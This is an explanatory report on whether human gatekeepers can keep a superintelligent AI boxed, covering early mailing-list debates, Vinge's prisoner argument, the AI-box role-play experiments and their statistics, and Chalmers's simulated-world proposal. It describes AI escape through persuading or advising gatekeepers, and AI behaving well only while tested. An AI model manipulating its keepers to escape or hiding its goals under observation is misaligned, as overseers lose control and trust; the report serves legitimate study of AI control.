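# Can a human gatekeeper keep a superintelligent AI boxed, and what could be done instead?

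## The box, the gatekeeper and the question, to 2001

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) hold that a person who controls the only exit can keep a far more intelligent AI confined for as long as they like, because they need only say no. Others hold that such an AI will sooner or later get out, most likely through that person, because it is far cleverer than they are and may try again and again.

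Both views appear in a December 1998 exchange on the Extropians mailing list, an online forum that began in 1991. According to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), many ideas about the dangers of AI were first aired there. Brian Atkins, a subscriber, asked whether anyone had discussed how to contain an AI securely. Many people on the list seemed to think that an AI would break out whatever its keepers did, which Atkins found "a little far-fetched". Dan Fabulich (1998) answered that a superintelligence would not have to defeat every security measure, because once it worked out that it was in a box and that people could let it out, it would only have to convince a few of them.

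In this report, a superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, including persuasion. A box is confinement that lets an AI affect the world only through a narrow channel that people control, such as a text terminal in a guarded room. The gatekeeper is the person or group who talks to the boxed AI and can release it. Release means a deliberate human decision to let the AI act outside the box. Escape means any way the AI gains influence outside the box that its keepers did not intend to give it.

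A gatekeeper who refuses every request for release can still let the AI escape. If the AI talks the gatekeeper into opening the box, that counts as release, however bad the reasons. But the AI can escape while the box stays closed if the gatekeeper follows advice that looks harmless and thereby gives it influence that nobody meant it to have.

### Three claims in one

The discussion site LessWrong lists two challenges in boxing an AI: preventing it from interacting with the world, and preventing it from convincing its keeper to let it out. People who say a box will hold often conflate three claims: that the box has no technical holes, that nobody can persuade the gatekeeper to open it, and that both will stay true forever.

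Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others. Inspecting the computers reveals nothing about the gatekeeper's character. A gatekeeper's refusal to release the AI for a month is no evidence about the hardware, and only weak evidence of how the same person will behave after ten years. Fabulich granted, at least for the sake of argument, that the technical defences might hold, and focused entirely on the people. The reply that a gatekeeper need only say no also addresses the people and not the hardware.

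Confidence in the box requires all three claims to hold, so a sceptic needs only one to fail. But sceptics overreach if they conclude, because no security is perfect, that this AI will find the flaw while this box is in use. The keepers also may not need the box to hold for ever. If they need it only until something safer is ready, the claim about time covers only those years, and how the risk accumulates over them is a separate calculation. LessWrong reports the opinion that long-term boxing is unlikely to work, which is compatible with a box that works for a while.

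### Why an AI would try, and why the box has an opening

None of this would matter if the AI had no reason to leave the box. The usual argument that it would have one is that certain intermediate aims tend to help an agent whatever its final goal: staying in operation, keeping its goal intact, acquiring resources and avoiding interference. The argument doesn't require the AI to be malicious or to love freedom as humans do. These intermediate aims are called instrumental goals, and the hypothesis that sufficiently capable agents with very different final goals will converge on them is called instrumental convergence. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested the example of a program whose only task is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics. Such a program might conclude that it needed more computers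 and set about taking over the Earth's. If it started in a box, those computers would be outside, as would the people who could switch it off, so leaving would help it complete its task, as it would help with most other tasks. Instrumental convergence describes a tendency, and there may be exceptions, such as an AI with a modest goal that it can achieve entirely inside the box, but keepers who knew they had built such an AI would have little need of a box.

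Atkins had pictured a large corporation that builds a superintelligence to beat its rivals and keeps it in a secure room, cut off from the Internet, with very strict procedures for the staff. Billy Brown (1998) asked what the corporation would have it do. It could write programs for computers outside the room or design machines for people to build, though no human would understand either. It could also recommend solutions to social and economic problems for people to act on. All of these uses require something to leave the room, so a policy of letting nothing out would prevent them. Brown allowed that an AI somewhat above the human level might yield something useful this way, but he thought anything that came out of a superintelligence would be a trap.

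Brown asserted that last step without giving a reason why a short, checkable answer must be as dangerous as an incomprehensible machine. His question doesn't depend on it. An AI whose output nobody ever reads may be perfectly safe, but it is no use to its owners. Restricting an AI's input raises the same difficulty. In a 1966 passage that lukeprog quotes, Cade considered a government that takes advice from a machine of superhuman intelligence. The government gets worse decisions if it restricts the machine's data, but if it restricts nothing, it has virtually surrendered control of the nation to the machine's judgment.

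Keepers who want to be able to release an AI that turns out to be trustworthy need a gatekeeper who can, in principle, be convinced to let it out. If the gatekeeper can never be convinced, the keepers cannot put a good AI to full use.

### From the power switch to the ultraintelligent machine

The earliest version of the gatekeeper is an operator who can switch the machine off. In a 1951 warning quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), Alan Turing supposed that people might keep thinking machines "in a subservient position" by turning off the power at strategic moments, but he thought that humans as a species would still feel greatly humbled. He seems not to have expected this control to last, because in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, from the same year, he wrote that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

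A switch is useful only if someone knows in time to use it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) pointed out that people may understand what a machine is doing only long after it has finished, so the criticism they can in theory make of its work may come too late to matter. He compared them to a driver who reacts too slowly to stop the car before it hits a wall. The best-known argument against confinement would later rely on this point about slow humans and fast machines, though Wiener was not discussing a box or a machine that persuades people.

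In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) described the kind of machine that a box would have to hold. He developed the paper from talks of October 1962 and January 1963, according to his own note, which is reprinted with the central passage in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

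The condition is strange because Good offered no method of control himself and expected the machine to provide one. A machine that explains honestly and completely how to control it is already cooperating, and an uncooperative machine's explanation is of little use unless people can check it. Although Good had noticed the problem of control, he was enthusiastic about ultraintelligent machines, and he opened the paper by stating that human survival depends on building one early.

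lukeprog also excerpts Good's other writings on the subject. In 1959 Good thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. By 1970 he rejected the proposal that people simply stand ready to cut the power. He argued that the machine could advise on who its operators should be and could in time replace them, so people had better watch the "motivation" of machines as they do that of politicians. This is an early form of the argument that the person at the switch is the weak point, but it assumes a machine that already advises on appointments and policy, which is a far wider channel of communication than any box would allow. In 1982 Good wrote that philosophers had not solved the problems that apparently had to be solved before anyone could design an ethical machine, and he would not rule out building the ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it for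 the solutions.

### Vinge's prisoner

Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, made the argument against confinement that later writers quote most. Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction novelist, wrote the paper for a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. He was answering Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology. Drexler agreed that superhuman intelligences were coming and threatened the human position, but argued that people could surround them with rules or physical confinement and then examine and use their results safely. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical".

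He argued by comparing the AI to a person confined to a house, with only limited data access to masters outside who think a million times more slowly. Over years of their own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

The comparison needs three premises, the most obvious of which is speed. If the prisoner thinks a million times faster than its masters, one minute for them is nearly two years for the prisoner, and it can do five years of planning in less than three minutes of outside time. Vinge thought that such an entity would probably burn out in a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks would still give it more than 57,000 years.

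The prisoner must also have a useful channel, because thousands of years of thought change nothing in the world unless the masters read its advice and act on it. This premise is harder to satisfy than it looks, because the masters read and respond at human speed. In three minutes a person can read perhaps a page or two. The prisoner can therefore spend five years on a single page, but it can't learn how the masters took that page until they respond. Its speed gives it much more time to prepare each attempt but hardly changes the number of attempts it can make.

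Vinge's story also requires the masters to keep the prisoner running, and keep listening, long enough for its planning to succeed. This takes them very little time, since one second of operation is more than eleven days for the prisoner. But that ratio is an assumption about a machine the masters own. If they could slow it to the pace of human thought, they would remove most of its advantage in the story, and also much of the reason for having it.

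Vinge asserted the last step of his argument with the words "there is little doubt" and did not try to prove it. The reader has to judge whether a clever person with years to plan would find such advice. That is quite plausible for a mind of human quality whose human masters want its help, but less plausible if they accept only answers they can check.

He called this merely faster kind of mind "weak superhumanity" and thought "strong superhumanity", which would involve more than a higher clock speed, would be worse. To convey the difference, he asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. The question helps his case, because a strongly superhuman prisoner might think of things its keepers could not conceive. It also shows a limit of the house comparison. If no amount of speed gives a dog human insight, speed alone cannot guarantee that the human-level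 prisoner finds a way out.

In the terms defined above, Vinge's prisoner escapes. Its masters take some advice that frees it as a side effect, but they never decide to free it. A gatekeeper who is resolved to say no can answer Fabulich but cannot yet answer Vinge.

Vinge was no more convinced by the other half of Drexler's proposal, which was to build rules into the machine's mind. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous design. People who keep a machine in a physical box face the same pressure from rivals who don't.

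### The mailing-list debate

Eliezer Yudkowsky (1998), later one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, put figures on that pressure in his own reply to Atkins. His rough guesses were that reasonable software security might slow an AI down by a factor of a thousand, and that such a delay would give less scrupulous groups an AI ten years earlier. He also treated flaws in the software, flaws in the physical machine and the manipulation of people as separate issues, so solving one would leave the others unsolved.

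He also conceded that "no matter what you do" was maybe too extreme, and that there was maybe a 5% chance that nothing would go wrong. He meant the number rhetorically, but after this concession the sceptic no longer has to prove that the AI is certain to get out, only that no sane person would bet the planet on its staying in. That claim is easier to defend, and it depends partly on what the alternatives are.

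A year later Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: purpose of AIs*, considered how a keeper's chances depend on how much smarter the AI is. He imagined guarding a mildly superhuman AI, with sixteen times the processing power of a human and four times his own intelligence, on an isolated computer with only a text terminal. If he began absolutely determined not to let it out, he thought it "might be a fair fight", but he expected to lose eventually if he let it talk and did not destroy the machine. He gave himself no chance against an AI much more intelligent than that.

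In the same message, Yudkowsky added that in real life he would let the AI out immediately, because he was its friend and believed that releasing it was the correct decision. He suspected that anyone reflective enough to resist would come to the same view. This worry differs from manipulation because a gatekeeper may open the box after examining and accepting an argument, and whether that counts as a failure depends on whether the argument was right. Nobody on the list could test these predictions about gatekeepers. The first role-plays, in which one person played the AI and another the gatekeeper, came in 2002.

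### What the keepers might wait for

If a box can hold for some years but perhaps not for ever, its value depends on what arrives in the meantime. Writers had raised most of the candidates by 2001:

- Enhanced humans, whose intelligence biological or technical means have raised, and who might be a better match for the AI. This is intelligence augmentation, which Vinge thought might come more easily than AI itself.
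- Uploads, or working computer emulations of particular human brains. Peter McCluskey, in *Re: Geniebusters*, imagined that one could scan and emulate a brain while understanding little more than how to simulate a neuron.
- A friendly AI, whose goals are good for humanity and stay so as it changes itself. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) made this a problem of design and understanding more than of computing power, according to the summary by Alex_Altair, in *Creating Friendly AI*.
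- A provably friendly AI, whose key safety properties come with a mathematical proof that people can check.
- Help from the boxed AI with any of these, as Good proposed for philosophy, at the price of acting on what comes out of the box.

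## The AI-box experiments, 2002 to the present

In 1999 Yudkowsky predicted that he would eventually lose if he had to guard a mildly superhuman AI and let it talk. In 2002 he played the AI in private online conversations with people who were sure they could keep it boxed. In this role-play, called the AI-box experiment, the gatekeeper wins by not releasing the AI.

In *AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) announced the first two games to the SL4 mailing list on 6 July 2002 and gave the argument behind them as a dialogue. One speaker wants to keep a new AI in sealed hardware, with a single channel to its programmers, until they are convinced that it is safe. The other answers that this might work for an AI below the human level, but that a transhuman AI, one that thinks faster and better than people do, would make them want to let it out. The first speaker replies that they can always say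 no, and cannot imagine any words that would change that. The second then proposes a bet in which the two will talk for at least two hours, and the first speaker, as gatekeeper, will get $10 if the AI is still in the box at the end.

The next day Yudkowsky described the people he was answering, who proposed to build an AI and keep it boxed until it convinced them that it was friendly. Under this plan, an unfriendly AI that can convince the gatekeeper gets out as easily as a friendly one. A gatekeeper could demand better evidence than a feeling of conviction, but the game doesn't address what evidence should be required. It tests whether anyone can persuade the gatekeeper, not whether the box has technical holes.

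Yudkowsky thought this one test could settle the matter. Another subscriber, Colin Hales, suggested that an AI able to talk its way past its gatekeeper would never be in the box in the first place. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but he expected people to keep proposing better boxes, such as a sealed laboratory around the computer. He considered all of them moot if humans could not keep the AI in.

### The rules

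Before the first two games the players agreed only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum. After the second game Yudkowsky wrote a fuller protocol for future players, and he noted that he had kept to the AI player's part of it voluntarily both times. The main rules, in his order, are these:

1. The AI player may offer the gatekeeper nothing of real value. The AI can promise anything inside the story, but the only real money is the "handicap", a sum that the AI player pays if the gatekeeper keeps the box shut.
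2. The AI wins only if the gatekeeper really and voluntarily decides to let it out. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words does not count. Neither does a concession that a real AI could obviously use to get loose.
3. The gatekeeper must talk to the AI for the agreed minimum time and cannot destroy it before then.
4. The gatekeeper cannot stall with demands that nobody can act out. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the game skips ahead a week.
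5. The gatekeeper alone has both the power and the right to release the AI, and may not consult friends or refer the AI to a committee.
6. The AI player is free of the ethical limits that usually govern persuasion, and the gatekeeper cannot know whether the AI is honest.
7. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including bad logic, flat refusal and dropping out of character.
8. If the gatekeeper runs a test on the AI inside the story, the AI player supplies the result.
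9. The gatekeeper has the final word in any dispute about the rules.
10. Neither player ever reveals anything except the outcome, unless both agree.

Yudkowsky intended the experiment to resolve a disputed question, not to be a fair contest. He wrote that if one side had no chance of winning, that would be a legitimate answer.

The gatekeeper also decides the result, because the AI has not won until the gatekeeper sends a public message admitting the release. Michael Wiik, another subscriber, called the protocol ridiculous because the AI player might lie, starting with the promise to follow it. Yudkowsky replied that the AI player could not cheat without the gatekeeper's consent, and that getting this consent would itself show something. This rule protects the gatekeeper from a dishonest opponent, but the two players could still agree to give the public a false report.

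The transcripts stayed secret because Yudkowsky did not want people to read one and conclude that they would have held out. People who did not know what had happened to the gatekeeper would find it harder to convince themselves that it could not happen to them.

### The games

Nathan Russell released Yudkowsky in March 2002 and David McFadzean released him in July. Those were the only games on public record until Yudkowsky's *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008) disclosed three more. People had begun to offer him thousands of dollars if he could talk his way out. He checked that they could afford to lose the money, won the first of these games, lost the next two, and then stopped because he disliked the person he turned into when he started to lose. A sceptical wiki article, *AI-box experiment*, names Russell Wallace as one of the two gatekeepers who held out. Wallace wrote that he had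 treated release as a serious question throughout but had never been close to agreeing to it.

Others took up the game. Tuxedage, a member of LessWrong, lost as the AI in January 2013 but became convinced that winning was far easier than most people assumed. Tuxedage (2013), in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, tried to support this view with two more games, winning one as the gatekeeper and the other as the AI, when a gatekeeper called SoundLogic opened the box. Tuxedage lost twice more within the month and ended 2013 with three wins and three losses as the AI.

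Much less is certain about a series by Justin Corwin, who played the AI against a number of people. A reader who commented on Tuxedage's post recalled such a series, but called their own memory of it "extremely fallible". As the reader remembered it, the gatekeepers probably came from outside the LessWrong community. One of them, a religious woman, refused to discuss release past a certain point, and all the others let the AI out. The reader acknowledged that the player might have made it all up. Someone else pointed to a July 2002 message on SL4 as the likely origin. The reader gave no number of games, so the series cannot be used to calculate a success rate. That is unfortunate, because it would bear directly on the complaint that only people steeped in these ideas ever lose.

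The most detailed account by a losing gatekeeper is datawitch's *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (2024). At first, datawitch dismissed a challenge from a housemate, Ra, because losing seemed impossible. They played by text from separate rooms, with no money at stake and no prior announcement on LessWrong, although datawitch had told a few friends. After about four hours, datawitch released the AI, exhausted and hardly able to believe it.

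A gatekeeper can win the game while giving the AI dangerous access to the outside world. *I played as AI in AI Box, and it was generally frustrating* describes a game that the AI player lost to an anonymous gatekeeper after two hours and twenty minutes. By then, the gatekeeper had given the AI access to the medical databases of 500 hospitals and to live video from people's phones, and had let it release nanobots into the atmosphere. None of this counts as a win for the AI under Yudkowsky's second rule, but in a real box it would be a disaster, even if the gatekeeper could still claim never to have released the AI. Because the game measures release and ignores most forms of escape, a gatekeeper's win is weaker evidence that boxing works than it seems.

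| Date | AI player and gatekeeper | Stakes | Length | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Yudkowsky, Nathan Russell | AI player pays $10 on losing | 2 hours or more | Released | Yudkowsky |
| July 2002 | Yudkowsky, David McFadzean | AI player pays $20 on losing | About 4 hours | Released | Yudkowsky |
| By 2008 | Yudkowsky, three gatekeepers | Gatekeepers risk up to $5,000 | – | One released, two did not | *Shut up and do the impossible!* |
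| Probably 2002 | Justin Corwin, several gatekeepers | – | – | All but one released, from a reader's memory | Tuxedage (comments) |
| January 2013 | Tuxedage, one gatekeeper | – | – | Not released | Tuxedage |
| September 2013 | Fjoelsvider, Tuxedage | – | – | Not released | Tuxedage |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage, SoundLogic | – | – | Released | Tuxedage |
| Late September 2013 | Tuxedage, two further games | – | – | Not released in either | Tuxedage |
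| About 2015 | Two friends, unnamed | – | – | Not released | datawitch (comments) |
| 2024 | Ra, datawitch | None | About 4 hours | Released | datawitch |
| – | Unnamed player, anonymous gatekeeper | – | 2 hours 20 minutes | Not released | *I played as AI in AI Box* |

### What three wins in five can show

Yudkowsky's five games are the only set in which one player has disclosed both wins and losses for a known number of games at both high and low stakes. Suppose he had the same chance *p* of winning each game, independently of the others. The usual exact method for estimating *p* keeps every value that gives at least a 2.5 percent chance of winning as many games as he did or more, and at least a 2.5 percent chance of winning as many or fewer.

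If the AI player wins each game with probability *p*, the chance of three or more wins in five games is 10*p*³(1−*p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1−*p*) + *p*⁵, which drops to 2.5 percent when *p* is about 0.15. The chance of three or fewer wins is 1 − 5*p*⁴(1−*p*) − *p*⁵, which drops to 2.5 percent when *p* is about 0.95. The 95 percent interval for *p* therefore runs from roughly 15 to 95 percent, so three wins in five games are consistent with a player who gets out about one time in seven or one who almost always does.

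Yudkowsky won both of the low-stakes games but only one of the three high-stakes ones. This pattern is suggestive, but it can't be attributed to the money alone. If the stakes made no difference and three wins fell at random among five games, both low-stakes games would be among the wins 30 percent of the time. The gatekeepers also changed. According to *Shut up and do the impossible!*, the later ones were mostly curious and did not seem sincerely convinced that no transhuman AI could persuade them.

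The interval also assumes that the five gatekeepers were a random sample of possible gatekeepers, which they were not. Outside Yudkowsky's own games, nobody knows how many games people have played without reporting them. A commenter on datawitch's post suspected that gatekeepers who win as expected don't write it up, and gave their own unreported win as an example. If the AI won ten games out of 100, and players posted about every AI win but only one AI loss in nine, readers would see ten wins and ten losses and conclude that the AI gets out half the time.

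Tuxedage, who had good reason to make winning look achievable, believed in 2013 that the AI had won very few of the many games people had played. Knowing only about wins also affected how one reader judged Yudkowsky's record. This reader had heard only of his two early wins before the 2008 post, and after learning of his two losses became more sceptical and offered him odds of 20 to 1 on another game.

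### Commitment, money and volunteers

The earliest serious objection came two days after the announcement. Hal Finney, another subscriber, was impressed by the results but wondered how committed the gatekeepers had been. They said they were firm, but he wanted to know what they imagined would happen if they changed their minds, and why they wanted to keep the AI in the box at all. He proposed that other people question each gatekeeper in public before the game and suggest reasons for keeping the box shut. Readers could then see how convinced the gatekeeper was, and a change of mind would mean more.

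Yudkowsky called this a very interesting point, said he would suggest it the next time, and added the proposal to his page of rules. He does not mention any such questioning in his account of the three later games, so Finney's doubt still applies to them. The 2024 game resolves it only in part. datawitch was certain of winning, but Finney was asking about a gatekeeper's reasons, and someone can be sure of their own will to resist and still have no strong reason to do so once the conversation becomes interesting.

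Money is a crude substitute for such a reason. In 2002 a gatekeeper stood to win $10 or $20 by holding out, and datawitch, a well-paid software engineer, skipped the payment because $20 would have made no difference. The gatekeeper who lost the first of Yudkowsky's expensive games later wrote that he had planned to ignore the money because he was interested in the methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone who had a real motive outside the game to win. Two commenters on datawitch's post shared this doubt and offered, as gatekeepers, to bet at least $10,000 against an AI player's $1,000. At those odds an AI player breaks even by winning one game in eleven, or about 9 percent. Anyone who expected to beat these gatekeepers even 15 percent of the time, the bottom of the 15 to 95 percent range, would therefore expect to profit. The first commenter predicted that nobody would accept.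 Still, an offer is weaker evidence than a game, and someone who expects to win one time in seven may well not want to risk $1,000 and an unpleasant evening.

No sum of money reproduces the real situation. Another commenter pointed out that datawitch had known that releasing Ra would not unleash a dangerous superintelligence, and asked what the game could show about someone who believed it might. datawitch conceded that the stakes were lower but replied that the challenge was also much easier, because a gatekeeper had to hold out for two hours rather than a working life, against an opponent who was not superintelligent and could leave only with permission. These differences have opposite effects on how likely a gatekeeper is to give in, and datawitch did not claim that they cancel out. A real keeper would have far stronger reasons to refuse, but might also have reasons to agree that no player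 of a game has, because a real AI could deliver real benefits.

Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only with people who advocated boxing a transhuman AI and could not imagine how it might persuade them. This makes sense as a way to challenge that opinion, but it selects people for their confidence, which may have nothing to do with their resistance to persuasion. Other gatekeepers volunteered out of curiosity. SoundLogic told Tuxedage beforehand that being unable to imagine an effective argument seemed a glaring hole in one's knowledge, and that it would be interesting to find out. The wiki article *AI-box experiment* criticizes the selection of players more harshly, claiming that Yudkowsky beat his own acolytes and lost to outsiders. A reader of Tuxedage's post made a similar point more kindly, wondering whether people on LessWrong are too ready to take arguments seriously.

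If that is right, it matters for real boxes, because the people who guard an advanced AI are likely to be interested in AI, and some of them will enjoy a good argument. An organisation could choose keepers for their stubbornness, but nobody has run the game with keepers chosen that way.

Selection also affects who plays the AI. Readers of Tuxedage's post noticed that many people wanted to be gatekeepers but hardly anyone wanted to be the AI. The few who do play the AI may be unusually good at it. This biases estimates of what an ordinary person can do, but it matters less for the argument about superintelligence, because a superintelligence would be better than any of these players.

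### Secrecy

Keeping the transcripts private has made the experiment much weaker as evidence. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread that Byzantine Laser started on an online forum among players of a science-fiction role-playing game, one member who wrote as a scientist doubted that the games had taken place, because two people could simply agree to say they had. Commenters on datawitch's post suggested other ways the same public announcement could have come about. The AI player might have bribed the gatekeeper, or a gatekeeper who already worried about AI might have decided that a reported release would make others take the danger seriously.

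Outright fraud is not the most likely explanation. Arenamontanus, a member of the role-playing forum who knew some of the people involved, vouched for their sincerity and found it hard to believe that Yudkowsky would invent the results. Yudkowsky also disclosed two defeats that he could have kept secret. In a later game, a third person read the full log of Tuxedage's win over SoundLogic and confirmed that both players had followed the rules. A commenter on datawitch's post proposed making such checks routine by having a trusted reader publish only the answers to a few questions, such as whether any real payment had changed hands. This would address the suspicion of cheating without exposing either player.

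Yudkowsky's reason for secrecy has some force, because a reader who feels sure of resisting what one gatekeeper heard still doesn't know what the same player would have tried on them. datawitch gave a second reason, that they had said many things they would not want posted on LessWrong and thought the conversation would have gone differently without the expectation of privacy. But secrecy also hides whether the gatekeeper gave in to something that would exist in a real box or only in a game between two people who know each other. Without this information, nobody can say how far a result applies to real boxes, and people who train real gatekeepers cannot learn from the failures.

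Asked later whether releasing the AI still seemed right, SoundLogic was at first unsure, then said no after a fair bit of thought. The decision had not been a momentary lapse, because the willingness to open the box had lasted quite a while. This one case counts against the most charitable reading of a gatekeeper's loss, that the gatekeeper rightly accepted a sound argument. If the willingness to release an AI fades after the conversation ends, keepers could also require a delay between the decision and the act. The game's rules prevent such a delay by letting the AI player skip ahead to the next conversation.

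### The duty to listen

Many people's first reaction is that the gatekeeper doesn't have to listen. A forum user quoted in *Shut up and do the impossible!* boasted that they could type "No" every few minutes for two hours while reading other web pages. Yudkowsky's rules require the gatekeeper to stay engaged and not turn away from the screen to listen to music. Tuxedage thought these rules still allowed a gatekeeper to browse the web and answer every message with a single letter. Tuxedage considered this against the spirit of the experiment and banned it in a revised set of rules.

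Real keepers can leave the room, so a critic can object that these requirements create the weakness that the game is meant to reveal. Two of the releases do not fit this objection. McFadzean and datawitch each had to listen for two hours, and each let the AI out at about the four-hour mark. They could have stopped at two hours and won. Yudkowsky made this point about the McFadzean game when he corrected Finney, who had assumed that the persuasion took only two hours. He said that past the minimum, the AI can continue only as long as the gatekeeper is willing to listen. The compulsory period may have drawn both gatekeepers in, but they let the AI out after choosing to continue.

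A gatekeeper who never reads anything would surely win but would get no use out of the AI. A more sensible gatekeeper could read less, read only certain kinds of answer, or stop when a conversation turns to release. None of the games tests such a policy, because in all of them the gatekeeper agreed to an open-ended conversation on any topic.

The gatekeepers also agreed to face the AI alone. In the role-playing forum, Arenamontanus passed on a colleague's counterexample that prisoners presumably argue for their release all the time, yet very few get out that way. In a prison, no single guard decides, guards who break the rules face sanctions, and others check their decisions. Another member added that psychologists talk to prisoners regularly but do not carry the keys. Arenamontanus accepted the comparison but cautioned that nobody knows whether such a system would work against a superintelligence,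 and that an AI might not need the keys if people outside acted on advice that looked innocent. Yudkowsky had suggested variants for others to run, including one with a committee of gatekeepers and one in which a third party judges whether the AI has tricked its keepers into accepting a harmful gift.

### From a human player to a superintelligence

The experiment is mainly used to argue that a superintelligence could persuade a human gatekeeper to release it. A human playing the AI, with a few hours and a text channel, has talked determined people into opening the box, and a superintelligence would be at least as persuasive as that human.

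The argument succeeds against the claim Yudkowsky set out to refute, that no words could ever move a person who has firmly resolved to say no. That claim covers everybody, so one real release by a gatekeeper who meant to hold out is enough to defeat it, regardless of the sample size or the bias in who volunteers or reports. Given several reports from different players, at least one such release more likely than not occurred. The games also discredit a common kind of evidence for the box, a gatekeeper's inability to imagine giving in. McFadzean and datawitch both found it impossible to imagine losing, and both lost.

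If an AI player's win should make someone more confident that gatekeepers can fail, a loss should make them at least slightly less confident. Some people think only the wins count as evidence, and datawitch wrote that even a gatekeeper's win would not have shown much about holding out against a real superintelligence. This is nearly right, because a loss can change someone's confidence much less than a win does. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that skilled humans can sometimes persuade a gatekeeper to let them out, and expects them, if so, to succeed in one game out of five. A single genuine win raises the 50 percent to certainty, while a single loss lowers it only to about 44 percent. The many unreported losses therefore matter, but it would take a great many of them to cancel one real success.

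The argument can't be used to predict how often a real gatekeeper would give way. Its second premise compares a superintelligence with a human player in the same circumstances, but a real gatekeeper's circumstances differ from those in the games. No one has played against a gatekeeper who had training, a strong reason to refuse, colleagues to consult and permission to walk away. If such gatekeepers resist human players every time, the games so far don't help us judge whether they would also resist something much cleverer.

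The article *AI-box experiment* argues that a wider gap in intelligence can make persuasion harder, and invites the reader to try convincing a two-year-old that they do not want a cookie. The example has some weight, because a toddler resists by not following the argument, and an adult gatekeeper could try to do the same. But parents get their way with toddlers fairly often, mostly without winning a debate, and greater intelligence includes knowing when an argument will not work. Five games among acquaintances cannot show how far persuasion can improve beyond the best human level. That would take controlled studies with many subjects.

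Yudkowsky's own page of rules describes the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence". Arenamontanus wanted someone to repeat the experiment properly and publish it with full transcripts, perhaps using a group of gatekeepers instead of one, so that academics could cite it as more than an anecdote. It was hard to find people to do this. Those who work on the ethics of AI were mostly convinced already and thought their time better spent on other problems, while a surprising number of AI researchers, in Arenamontanus's view, did not yet realise that an AI could be hard to control.

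## A sealed box or a useful one, 2009 to 2017

While the role-players argued about the gatekeeper's resolve, philosophers and AI researchers studied communication between the AI and its keepers. They asked how much people could limit what they told an AI, and what they let it say, before it was no longer worth building.

### Chalmers's simulated world

The philosopher David Chalmers, then at the Australian National University, proposed the most thoroughly sealed box in October 2009, in a talk at the Singularity Summit. He used "singularity" to mean the runaway growth of machine intelligence that Good had called an intelligence explosion, and he wanted a "leakproof" one. He expected it to come from simulated evolution. According to Wood (2009), in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation*, Chalmers thought this could be the safest route as well as the most likely one if people followed four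 rules: create the AI in a simulated world, give it no "red pills", allow no external input and go slowly. The red pill comes from the film *The Matrix*, in which swallowing one takes a person out of a simulated world.

Most plans for a box restrict what the AI can send out. Chalmers cared at least as much about what it could learn, and said the key was "preventing information from leaking in". People would watch the simulated beings, who could not see how the people reacted. This addresses the weakness the AI-box experiment was meant to expose, which is that an AI might persuade its gatekeeper to release it. Vinge's prisoner knows it has masters and can plan what to tell them, whereas an AI that grew up with no sign of human beings would not know there was anybody to persuade.

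Chalmers also liked simulation because it let people keep control. According to The New Atlantis's live report from the conference, he suggested that people monitor new intelligences as they appear and terminate the undesirable ones.

Readers of Wood's post objected at once. Darren Reynolds asked what the point of running a leakproof simulation would be, since no information could ever leave it. Martin Budden doubted that anyone could design one. He also thought that an AI raised apart from people might be too alien to talk to and would see them as jailers, while one that grew up among them might feel some affection for its "rather dimwitted parents". Another reader, gwern, expected that a simulated world rich enough to grow an AI would need constant data and repairs from its operators. If so, ordinary maintenance would break the rule against input, because each repair would depend on something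 the operators had seen inside.

### The retreat

When Chalmers turned the talk into a paper in 2010, he conceded most of this. He now thought a truly leakproof singularity was impossible, or at least pointless, because an AI has to affect people in some way to be useful or even interesting to them. At a minimum, they have to observe it, and once they do, information has left the simulation and begun to influence them.

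Chalmers had also grown more worried about the information an AI receives. He used "AI+" for an AI above the human level and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest humans as they are beyond a mouse. He argued that an AI++ that could talk to people would get out if it wanted to. One that had only read human texts could learn enough psychology to behave in ways that would make its observers release it. Even without texts, it might infer something about people from the world they had designed for it. He concluded that confining a superintelligence to a virtual world was almost certainly impossible.

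Chalmers still supported confinement for the earlier stages. He thought people could reasonably expect to observe machines at or somewhat above the human level for a time without losing control. If the machines seemed benign, people could gradually relax the restrictions, first allowing limited communication and later giving them physical bodies and access to their own code. He no longer favoured terminating machines that did not seem benign, because he thought switching off conscious beings would be a form of genocide. People could instead keep them isolated and slow down the computer. This approach was for AIs built from scratch, though he would have preferred people to reach greater-than-human intelligence first by enhancing or uploading human brains.

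The plan depends on observers being able to recognise a benign AI by watching it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected this. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's notes on the book, states that developers can't rely on observing behaviour to find out whether an AI will do what they want. An AI that knows people are testing it has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are. Chalmers's ban on input helps, because an AI that suspects nothing has no reason to pretend. But this protection ends when developers start to remove the barriers. The AI then learns that people exist and that they control what it wants, so its earlier good behaviour becomes a poorer guide to what it will do next.

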